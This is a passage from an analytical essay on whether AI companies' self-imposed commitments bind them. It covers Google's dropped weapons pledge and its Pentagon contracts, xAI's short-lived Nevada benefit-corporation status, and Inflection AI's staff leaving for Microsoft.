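| April 2026 | Gemini on classified networks | Accepted "any lawful government purpose" |

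*Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) announced the July 2025 deal in general terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) gives more detail from the contract papers, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They commit Google and three competitors to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," with intended applications ranging from logistics to "warfighting."

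GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Gemini had the advantage of arriving early. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it only on August 31, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

The 2018 pledge would not have forbidden all of this. It covered only technology whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so, which excludes a chatbot that helps an officer write a memo. The classified deal would have tested the pledge most clearly, because CDO Magazine's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* (2026) lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the operations that classified networks support. Google deleted the pledge more than a year before signing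 that deal.

The drone contest is the best evidence that Google still had limits. Google entered, advanced, and then withdrew on February 11, 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting that Turner quotes. It told the government that it was withdrawing for lack of "resourcing." A company looking for praise would have publicized the ethical reason, but Google concealed it from the government. The sum at stake was small for Google, and the prize money was for the whole contest, not one entrant. Still, Google turned down weapons work a year after deleting its rule against such work, which suggests that someone with influence there cared about more than profit.

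### The classified agreement

Under the April 2026 contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making," in wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Google must also help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safety mechanisms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

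The "should not" in the clause expresses a wish that Google has no way to enforce. The clause may still help a little, since an officer who ignored it would have to explain why. A Google spokesperson defended the deal as "a responsible approach to supporting national security," according to Parameter.

Employees had tried to prevent the deal. About 250 signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their limits, and more than 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work altogether. The letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, argued that harmful uses could otherwise "occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them." Refusing all classified work would have been stricter than the 2018 pledge and would have denied the Pentagon some harmless uses. But employees could have checked whether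 Google was complying, whereas they could not check compliance with a rule about how the military uses a model on a secret network.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and set up a seven-person review body. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. By Turner's account they never did, and managers kept insisting that Google's leaders would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner was campaigning against the deal and concedes that readers cannot verify the private conversations, so this part of the account deserves some caution.

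Employee protest was enough to end Google's Maven contract in 2018 but not to stop a contract in 2026, although it worried the customer. In March, Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, according to a New York Times article that Turner quotes. Google now wanted the Pentagon's business, and its reputation for restraint had become a disadvantage. It may have accepted weak terms partly to prove that it would not back out again.

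A Google director then resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over current military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who also resigned that month, said that Google's oversight of military and classified uses was not meaningful. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and gives staff ways to raise concerns (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

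Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis were the two most senior signatories of the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge, and neither is known to have threatened to quit over the deal. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in court. He left in August to start a company in which Google will invest, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

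### Results of the four tests

| Test | 2014 agreement | Separate legal structure | 2018 weapons pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No result: the AGI clause never applied, and no refusal under the military limit is known | The founders spent years and goodwill on it; Google gave up nothing | Google gave up business in 2018, perhaps without a net cost |
| Loosening | Fails: the military limit is gone | No result: Google never adopted it | Fails: Google removed the pledge as military demand grew |
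| Amendment | Fails: Google owned the other party to the contract | The founders sought to take this power from Google, which refused | Fails: Google could change the text alone |
| Marketing | Poor: the public knew of a board but not its members or powers | No result: nobody advertised it | Mixed: clear text until 2025, misleading claims afterward |

The founders differ most clearly from Google in what they gave up. Hassabis and his colleagues seem to have sacrificed something for their attempt and received little public credit, which makes pure signaling unlikely between 2014 and 2021. Hassabis's later conduct is consistent with a gradual change in his views. He signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018, co-wrote the post that explained the end of Google's own pledge in 2025, and stayed when Google signed the classified deal. He may instead have kept his views and lost the power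 to act on them, but in that case he did not need to defend the end of Google's pledge in public.

Google's record fits signaling better than drift, because no episode before 2025 clearly shows it keeping the pledge when breaking it would have served the company better. Google aimed the signal mainly at its own employees and withdrew it once they had less influence over the company than the Pentagon did. Google may have honestly changed its mind about national security, but that explanation would be more convincing if it had kept any binding limit on autonomous weapons when it signed the classified deal.

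On the marketing test, the specificity of the 2018 principles and Google's open posting of the new version count in its favor. Hassabis's answer when the interviewer asked about military work counts against it. He said "Nothing's changed about our principles" after Google had deleted the whole list of things it would not do.

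## xAI's benefit-corporation status

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. It had dropped that status by May 9, 2024, but hardly anyone outside the company noticed until CNBC reported the change in August 2025. Google's deletion of its weapons pledge was easier to notice because the pledge was on a public web page, and reporters saw the change within days.

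It is unclear when xAI became a benefit corporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows that the company filed for-profit articles of incorporation on March 9, 2023. The Information first reported the benefit status at the end of that year, citing a filing from late November. Nevada lets an existing corporation adopt the status by amendment, so xAI may have been a benefit corporation from the start or become one in November. It kept the status for at most fourteen months, and perhaps less than six.

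### What the status required

A Nevada benefit corporation must pursue a general public benefit, which Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* defines as "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* (2023) quotes a purpose from xAI's filing that repeats this definition word for word. Nevada also lets a company name a specific benefit, such as the advancement of knowledge, and give it priority, but no press report mentions xAI doing either. Delaware would have required xAI to name at least one specific benefit.

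xAI's directors had to consider how their decisions affected employees, suppliers, customers, communities and the environment, as well as shareholders. They did not have to put any of these first. Directors of ordinary Nevada corporations may already consider such interests, so the status mostly turned a permission into a duty. A board could probably satisfy that duty by discussing pollution for ten minutes and then approving the most profitable plan.

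The reporting duty was more concrete. Within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year, a benefit corporation must send every shareholder a report on its social and environmental performance and post it on its website. The board must state in the report whether the company failed to pursue its purpose. The statute requires the company to use a standard developed by an outside body, but the company can apply the standard itself, and nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder considerably overstated the constraint when it wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance every year.

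Very few people could have enforced xAI's duties as a Nevada benefit corporation. The company itself can sue, as can a director, a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of stock, an owner of at least 5% of a parent company, or anyone else given that right in the company's articles or bylaws. A founder who wanted outsiders to hold the company to its purpose could have named a university or a safety institute, but xAI is not known to have named anyone. The company owes no damages for failing to create a public benefit, although a court can make it pay the plaintiff's legal costs if it broke the rules without justification.

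### Whether the status ever bound

xAI never delivered its annual reports, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes CNBC's findings. If the company used the calendar year, its first report was due by April 29, 2024, ten days before the date by which it had given up the status. At most one report can have come due, and xAI may have escaped even that one if it dropped the status before the deadline. Murray found that hardly any benefit corporations published their reports, so a missing one says little about xAI in particular. One report would also have cost very little to write, which makes it an unlikely reason for changing the company's legal form.

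A month after the change, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The pollution controls that the company and its supplier had promised were still missing when CNBC published its report more than a year later. By then the NAACP, a civil rights organization, was suing xAI under the Clean Air Act.

Keeping the status would not have stopped the turbines, so the timing does not show that xAI dropped it to clear the way for them. The directors could have considered the neighbors' air and approved the turbines anyway, and the neighbors could not have sued under the benefit statute. The Clean Air Act was a much bigger threat to xAI, and it applied whatever the company's legal form. xAI must have been planning the data center's power supply by May, and a benefit report would have had to cover the environmental effects. In the model's terms,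 *c* was no more than the awkwardness of that report.

### How the change came out

Nevada kept a record of the change, but in May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations, a year after xAI had dropped the status.

The same month, Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer in the suit against OpenAI, described xAI in a court filing as "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk." CNBC thought that even Toberoff was unaware of the change. That is plausible, because a lawyer has little to gain from a false statement that public records can disprove. But xAI knew, because it had filed the amendment. The description helped Musk, who was accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning a public mission.

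xAI has apparently never explained in public why it dropped the status. When Musk testified in April 2026, he agreed that xAI was a for-profit business, Local News Matters reports. That answer would have been equally true before the change, because a benefit corporation is also a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, and Musk replied that he had created OpenAI. "Why would I create another one?" he added. The lawyer does not seem to have asked about the benefit status.

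### The votes needed in Nevada and Delaware

Nevada law makes benefit-corporation status fairly hard to drop, at least formally. Two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock must approve, including shares that normally carry no vote. Delaware also required two-thirds of stockholders' votes until July 2020, when it lowered the threshold to a simple majority. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier* (2020) presents the reform as a way to attract more companies to the form, but the reform also made it easier to leave. The current Delaware Code sets no special vote for dropping the status.

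| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | General public benefit; specific benefits are optional | At least one specific benefit |
| Vote to drop the status | Two-thirds of every class and series, including nonvoting shares | A simple majority, unless the charter requires more |
| Report | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website | Every two years, to stockholders |

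Suppose a founder holds 90% of a company's votes, and outside investors own a series of nonvoting stock that makes up 6% of its shares. In Nevada, investors holding just over a third of that series, or about 2% of the company's shares, could block the removal of its benefit-corporation status. In Delaware, the founder could normally remove the status over their objection once the board had proposed doing so.

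xAI got past the higher barrier within fourteen months. Either Musk and his allies held two-thirds of every class, or other investors agreed to the change. xAI was a private company and did not publish who held its shares, so outsiders cannot tell which. Neither would be surprising. Only shareholders vote, and they seldom lose anything when their directors no longer have to consider anyone else. Nevada's rule increases the number of people who must consent but does not find anyone with a reason to refuse.

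The rule also gives more protection to investors who oppose the status than to those who want to keep it. Shareholders who object when a company adopts the status can require the company to buy their shares at market value, but the benefit-corporation chapter includes no such right for shareholders who object when the company gives it up.

Later in May 2024, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. If the new investors received their own series of stock, they would have gained a separate vote on removing the benefit-corporation status, so xAI would have needed fewer approvals to remove it before the deal closed. The investors may also have asked for the change. No public evidence connects the change to the funding, though, and investors of this kind would probably have approved the removal afterward too.

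As Delaware companies, OpenAI and Anthropic by default face the lower barrier to dropping benefit-corporation status, but OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust make the status harder to remove. xAI had no known body of this kind. Without one, a founder with enough votes can repeal the duty that the status imposes at any time.

### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

xAI no longer exists in the form it had in 2023. It acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI's parent on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX paid in stock, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, The Next Web (2026) reports.

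In May Musk said that xAI would cease to be a separate company, and in July the business officially took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October he said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence." He left it unclear whether this would be a legal change or only a new brand (Lange, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*).

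SpaceX is a Texas corporation whose stock trades on Nasdaq. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the public offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the directors. SpaceX warned investors that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes. No one without a financial stake in SpaceX has a role like that of Anthropic's trustees.

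If xAI had kept its benefit-corporation status, Nevada law might have given its investors some bargaining power in the 2026 merger with SpaceX. A merger that ends the status needs the same two-thirds vote of every class, and so does a sale of substantially all of the company's property. SpaceX might have avoided that vote by buying the parent company and leaving the Nevada company intact as a subsidiary. Still, the status would most likely have mattered in the merger, if it ever could have, and xAI had removed it almost two years earlier. There is no evidence that Musk was already planning the merger then.

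### Why xAI might have adopted the status

Signaling is an obvious explanation for xAI's choice of benefit-corporation status. Reporters immediately compared xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder noted that xAI was planning to raise at least $1 billion. A young company with a controversial founder had good reason to look as responsible as its competitors, and claiming the status required little more than a few lines in its articles of incorporation.

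However, xAI does not seem to have announced the status, which The Information found in a state filing. A company that wanted public credit would normally have issued a press release. xAI may have meant to signal to a smaller audience. Nevada requires every share certificate of a benefit corporation to carry the words "This entity is a benefit corporation," so investors would have known, and xAI could have told recruits privately.

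Musk may have adopted benefit-corporation status sincerely. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. But given that worry, and having watched OpenAI's nonprofit take on a commercial business, he had reason to want a stronger constraint than one his own shareholders could vote away. Perhaps his lawyers copied other AI companies and nobody thought about it much. The status was so easy to adopt and drop that a founder could have chosen it out of sincerity, cynicism or indifference.

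### Inflection AI and a charter that stayed in place

Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi, lost most of what its charter was supposed to govern, though the charter itself did not change. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started the company in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan moved to Microsoft, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees followed. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models.

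Inflection survived under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Its directors still had to balance profit against the public benefit, but Microsoft, whose directors had no such duty, now employed the people and could use the models that had made that duty important. Even Nevada's stricter rule would probably not have required a vote, because it covers a sale of substantially all of a company's property. Employees are not property, and Inflection kept the right to use the models it had licensed to Microsoft.

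Britain's competition regulator treated the hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger despite its legal form, then cleared it. A benefit corporation's charter includes no comparable review. A charter could require an outsider's consent to any large license, but it could not have kept the staff, because California, where Inflection was based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

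Microsoft had made a similar offer to OpenAI's employees four months earlier, and their threat to leave was enough to reverse the board's decision. In both cases the cost of amending the charter, *k*, did not matter much, because people could move to a company the charter did not bind. Suleyman's departure is not good evidence that he had adopted the status for show. Inflection had raised more than $1 billion, but its competitors had far more money, so even a sincere founder might have concluded that the mission had a better chance elsewhere.

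### Results of the four tests

The cost test gives no result for xAI because, as far as anyone outside the company knows, the status did not make it give up a sale, a product or an investor. One annual report may have come due, and xAI seems not to have written it. If so, the company paid little attention to the status, but the report would have cost too little for its absence to reveal much about xAI's motives.

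xAI does badly on the loosening test because it removed the whole constraint and put nothing in its place. The usual reading of a loosening does not quite apply, since there is no known episode in which the status had begun to bind. Drift is a poor explanation too, because xAI had no earlier period of sacrifice to drift from. The short life of the status mostly shows that the company placed little value on it as a constraint, and leaves open why xAI adopted it.

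Nevada's two-thirds rule for amendments was stricter than anything Delaware requires, but only shareholders could vote, and none had an obvious reason to object to a change. A sincere founder could have named an outside enforcer in the articles of incorporation at almost no expense.

xAI fails the marketing test over how it handled the change. It did little to advertise the status in 2023, which counts slightly in its favor. But it removed the status without telling the public, and a year later Musk's lawyer was still citing it in court.
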